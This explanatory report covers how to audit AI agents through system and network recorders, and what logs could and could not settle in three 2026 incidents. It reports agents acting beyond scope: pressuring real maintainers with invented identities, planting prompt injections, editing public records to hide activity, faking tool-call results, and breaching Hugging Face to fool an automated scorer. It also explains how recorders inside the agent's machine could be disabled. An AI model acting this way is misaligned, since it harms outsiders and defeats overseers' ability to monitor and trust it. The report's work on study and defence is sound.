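Bühler and colleagues tested malicious skill files, not hostile web pages, and their agent worked mainly through shell commands. King and colleagues included instructions hidden in web content, but their agent fetched that content with a tool instead of operating a browser. Neither study shows how well rules over system calls would work on an agent that clicks through an online shop.

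AgentSpy's rules would probably need substantial changes for agents that browse the web. An ordinary shopping page can contact dozens of advertising and analytics hosts, so an alert for every host outside an allow list would produce constant false alarms. The browser also has to open the files that hold its own cookies and saved passwords, but exempting it from the ban on reading credentials would also exempt a hijacked browser.

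AgentSpy's network rule would flag the unknown host on the kettle page, but it couldn't distinguish between the two form submissions any better than AgentSight could. The rules would be much more useful if a page exploited a bug in the browser and started a program from a temporary folder.

Comparing repeated runs would also be harder, because an advertising network may choose different hosts on each visit. That would lower the similarity score even if the agent did the same thing every time. Testers could reduce this variation by testing on a closed copy of the site, like the ones Google builds for Chrome's agent.

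### Trusting the recorder

Bühler and colleagues describe AgentSpy's evidence as independent of the agent, and it doesn't rely on what the agent says about itself. But auditd, Zeek and Falco all run inside the same virtual machine as the agent, so they are trustworthy only as long as that machine's kernel is. The host copies their logs out only after the run ends.

AgentSpy has a rule against gaining privileges, so Falco might raise an alert before a malicious script could take over the kernel and stop Falco's alerts. That alert helps only if it is still available at the end of the run. A network recorder on the host would keep logging connections after the guest's recorders had failed, but its logs wouldn't show which program had made them.

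King and colleagues face the same problem with strace, the program they use to record system calls inside a container. In their test of 30 sessions, run three at a time, none of the 8,240 recorded events appeared in the wrong session's log. But they acknowledge that a malicious agent could interfere with strace. The attempt would appear among the recorded system calls, though their detectors don't currently look for it.

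*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists the integrity of evidence as one of five requirements for auditing an agent, alongside the ability to recover what it did and determine who was responsible. Auditors can protect that integrity by collecting evidence where the agent can't reach it. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) describes a test environment with simulated services. The environment logs every tool call, saves its state before and after the run, and hides the scoring rules from the agent until the run is over. Comparing the saved states could reveal a change such as the Git backdoor, even if no rule had flagged it.

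*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a recorder that the processor's hardware separates from the agent's machine, so that an agent that takes over its own kernel still can't alter the log.

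## Three incidents of 2026 and what the logs could settle

Tests of AgentSpy and similar recorders used attacks that the researchers had planted themselves, so they knew what the logs should contain. Investigators didn't know this beforehand in three incidents in 2026, when agents acted outside the scope their operators had set. One agent posted data on a public website, several acted against real people and organisations during a British government test, and hundreds took part in an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

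### An upload to a paste service

A paste service is a website where anyone can post text and get a public address for it. In September 2026 OpenAI described an agent that had uploaded data to one because its browser tool needed an address to cite.

An interception proxy would record such an upload as a submission to the paste service, followed by a response containing the new address. A thief who wanted to collect the data later, without revealing a server of their own, would leave the same two entries. If R is the network record, it changes the odds of theft as follows:

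odds after = odds before × P(R | theft) / P(R | citation).

If the upload is equally likely under both explanations, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. An investigator who has only the network record will therefore keep whatever beliefs they already had about such agents.

Theft is also a plausible explanation for a paste upload. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) lists public paste services among the channels that agents used to send back results during that intrusion. A security team that began ignoring paste uploads after the citation case would have ignored those too.

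The trajectory could distinguish between the two explanations. If the model's reasoning mentions a missing source just before the upload and its final answer cites the new address, the citation explanation becomes much more likely. A tester could also repeat the task with a tool that accepts a local file as a source. If the uploads stop, the need for an address probably caused them.

The motive makes little difference to the owner of the data, because anyone who finds the address can read the text. Copies can also outlast the original. According to OpenAI's timeline of the Hugging Face intrusion, agents found login details in a public archive of old pastes.

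A search for uploads would also miss data that an agent puts in the URL of a page it opens. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log the URLs visitors request, so the site's log may still contain the data.

### 122 runs on the live internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what AI models can do, including whether they could carry out cyberattacks. Its *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must solve a security challenge. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, using virtual machines. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability.

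On 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, then reviewed every one with automated transcript scans and expert analysis.

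The alert was about the agent's use of Tor, an unusual route, and the behaviour itself had begun on 25 July. An agent that posts a comment on GitHub sends much the same requests as a programmer, so general network monitoring might have missed this agent if it had never used Tor. AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts, containing close to four million messages, for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

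AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained effort by one agent and weren't separate incidents, so a reviewer who divided that effort into larger steps would have counted fewer.

Counting runs avoids that problem. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included an unsanctioned action, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. A gap at least that large between the first two models would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. Some of the runs may have gone wrong because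 an earlier one did.

### What a closed web would have missed

AISI could have tested the agents on a closed copy of the web, like the one Google built for Chrome's agent. That would have protected the people the agents contacted, and it could still have recorded many of the attempts. The consequences would have been harder to reproduce:

| What AISI found | What a closed web would have lacked |
|---|---|
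| An agent used invented identities to pressure a project's maintainer into approving malicious code | A real maintainer, who refused |
| The agent sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their coding tools, to run malicious code | Recipients who could be fooled, or who could recognise the danger |
| The agent planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them | Outside AI systems that nobody at AISI had set up |
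| An agent left messages that agents in later runs used | A record that survived from one run to the next, if the testers reset the sites each time |

The planted instructions are indirect prompt injections in which the attacker is an agent, so an investigator can't assume that a person wrote a hostile page.

The builders of a closed web could have another model play the maintainer. They would learn whether the agent tries to deceive it, but not whether a real maintainer would notice. In the live test a maintainer did notice, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

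The public pages were also unreliable. When someone challenged the agent's proposal, the agent edited the record of its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An investigator who later read only those pages could have been misled, so the transcripts mattered even for events that happened in public.

The transcripts did not settle whether the agent believed the people were real. AISI calls the picture "mixed" and writes in its technical paper, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If the agent thought GitHub was part of the exercise, its behaviour would be weaker evidence of how it treats people it knows to be real, but the maintainer faced the same malicious code either way.

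The runs also can't show which part of the set-up was responsible. AISI's technical report lists five factors that may have contributed, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its scope. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, because the agent behaved similarly in other runs where it had the instructions it needed. Every run had open internet access and disabled filters, so comparing the runs can't show how much either contributed. AISI would need to do more runs, changing one of the two at a time.

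### Finding the operator of the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face had a much larger record. Its investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions from their logs, covering roughly four and a half days. That is about 160 actions an hour, which suggests automation, but a conventional attack program could also work at that speed. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, neither it nor OpenAI knew that OpenAI's agents were behind it.

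| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research environment, and responders let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal software service |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
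| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads responders to an evaluation, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the same order for the events from 16 to 20 July.

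The alert on 19 July concerned unusual calls to OpenAI's own identity systems. According to OpenAI, the activity behind it came after the intrusion and played no part in it. Responders therefore discovered the Hugging Face connection while investigating something else, when they found Hugging Face login credentials among files they had preserved from an account on an outside storage service.

They contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies compared their evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also found the name of an internal OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

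An unrelated intruder would be very unlikely to match on the credentials, the server name and the storage account. The credentials alone would have been weaker evidence, because two intruders can obtain the same password, and a server name in a log can be a decoy. Neither company could have made the comparison alone, because Hugging Face had the record of the intrusion and OpenAI had the record of its agents.

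These matches identified the operator, but investigators needed the agents' transcripts to identify the models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that a few may have used other models.

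### Alerts that did not stop the evaluation

The 27 June alert was for a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which services respond. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit known software flaws. They also saw that the agents were using an internal service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.

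The responders correctly traced the event to an evaluation within OpenAI, but knowing the source may have made the alert less worrying. An agent told to find security flaws can be expected to sweep ports, and it takes some thought to notice that this sweep was aimed at the wrong network. OpenAI doesn't explain the staff's reasoning, so this is only a plausible account of the mistake.

The evidence on 5 July was more serious. Responders took the compromised service offline and fixed the weakness they had found. But the incident response leaders did not realise how significant the message board was, and the evaluations resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

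OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. That may be true, but OpenAI made this assessment after it knew what to look for, and its report doesn't include the system's false alarm rate. Also, a missing alert wasn't the problem on 27 June.

A change in how staff respond may therefore matter more. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, knowing which evaluation caused the port sweep would not have been enough to keep it running.

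### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Hugging Face's logs could show which files an intruder opened, but not why. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' reasoning. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

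In ExploitGym, an agent proves that it has exploited a program by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI's report describes the intrusion as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR concludes instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The agents already had a way to produce the flags. METR's explanation is that they mistakenly thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

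A record of system calls or web requests can't show a belief like this. The agents downloaded private data from CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. An agent might take those files to find answers or to look for clues about scoring. The messages favour METR's reading, because many agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible and so would have had little reason to steal solutions.

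But the 700 agents may not all have had the same motive. METR also found that some joined because they were inclined to help the others, and that one coordinating agent hoped to find a connection to the programs it was supposed to exploit.

### Stated reasoning as evidence

A model's stated reason for an action may not be its actual cause, but some of the reasoning in these transcripts is more credible than an explanation given afterwards would be. The agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, and a model trying to look good to its readers would have left that out.

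The agents put much more effort into disguising their actions. METR found tool calls that agents had faked in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one, the log shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST" because the agent had arranged for a different command to run. METR found only small, obvious tests of this kind, though it acknowledges that better fakes would have been harder to detect.

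OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI means that no agent altered a stored log, because the log in METR's example correctly recorded a false result. A system record like AgentSpy's could expose the substitution by showing which command ran, if the agent had no access to the recorder.

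METR saw no similar interest in faking the reasoning, and isn't sure why. One possible explanation it gives is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning, so they may have had little reason to adjust it for a reader. If so, the reasoning would be more useful as evidence, but that depends on how a particular model was trained and might not hold for the next one.

An agent's reasoning can be a poor guide to what it will do, even when the reasoning is sincere. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined anyway. At least one called the activity malicious and stayed out, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the copy of METR's report on the forum LessWrong. A monitor that searched for acknowledgements of wrongdoing would have found them both among agents that took part and among those that didn't.

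The transcripts were also so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read and analyse most of the reasoning in them. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to a private project under an innocent description, and the model's analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR says it can't rule out that the model was deliberately misleading.

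Readers of the published report see less of the raw reasoning than METR did. OpenAI allowed METR to quote 30 passages, and METR paraphrased the rest. A commenter on the LessWrong copy criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms while taking credit for an independent investigation. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, but outsiders can't check the choice of passages.

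No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. This strongly suggests that hopeless tasks led agents to use the board, and the inference doesn't depend on what the agents wrote about their motives.

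In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also ran ExploitGym with the harness and standing instructions from its coding product. With this setup, the tendency to compromise outside systems could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. This is better evidence of cause than a model's explanation, because OpenAI changed something and measured the result. But it changed the harness and the instructions together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

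None of this explains how the model came to behave this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR treats that question as a separate investigation into training, which could take weeks or months. OpenAI has started one and reports that, during one of its training runs, the research model increasingly probed systems it wasn't supposed to touch and was sometimes rewarded for it. OpenAI measured the increase by reviewing the model's stated reasoning, so part of the increase could be due to the model describing its actions more explicitly.
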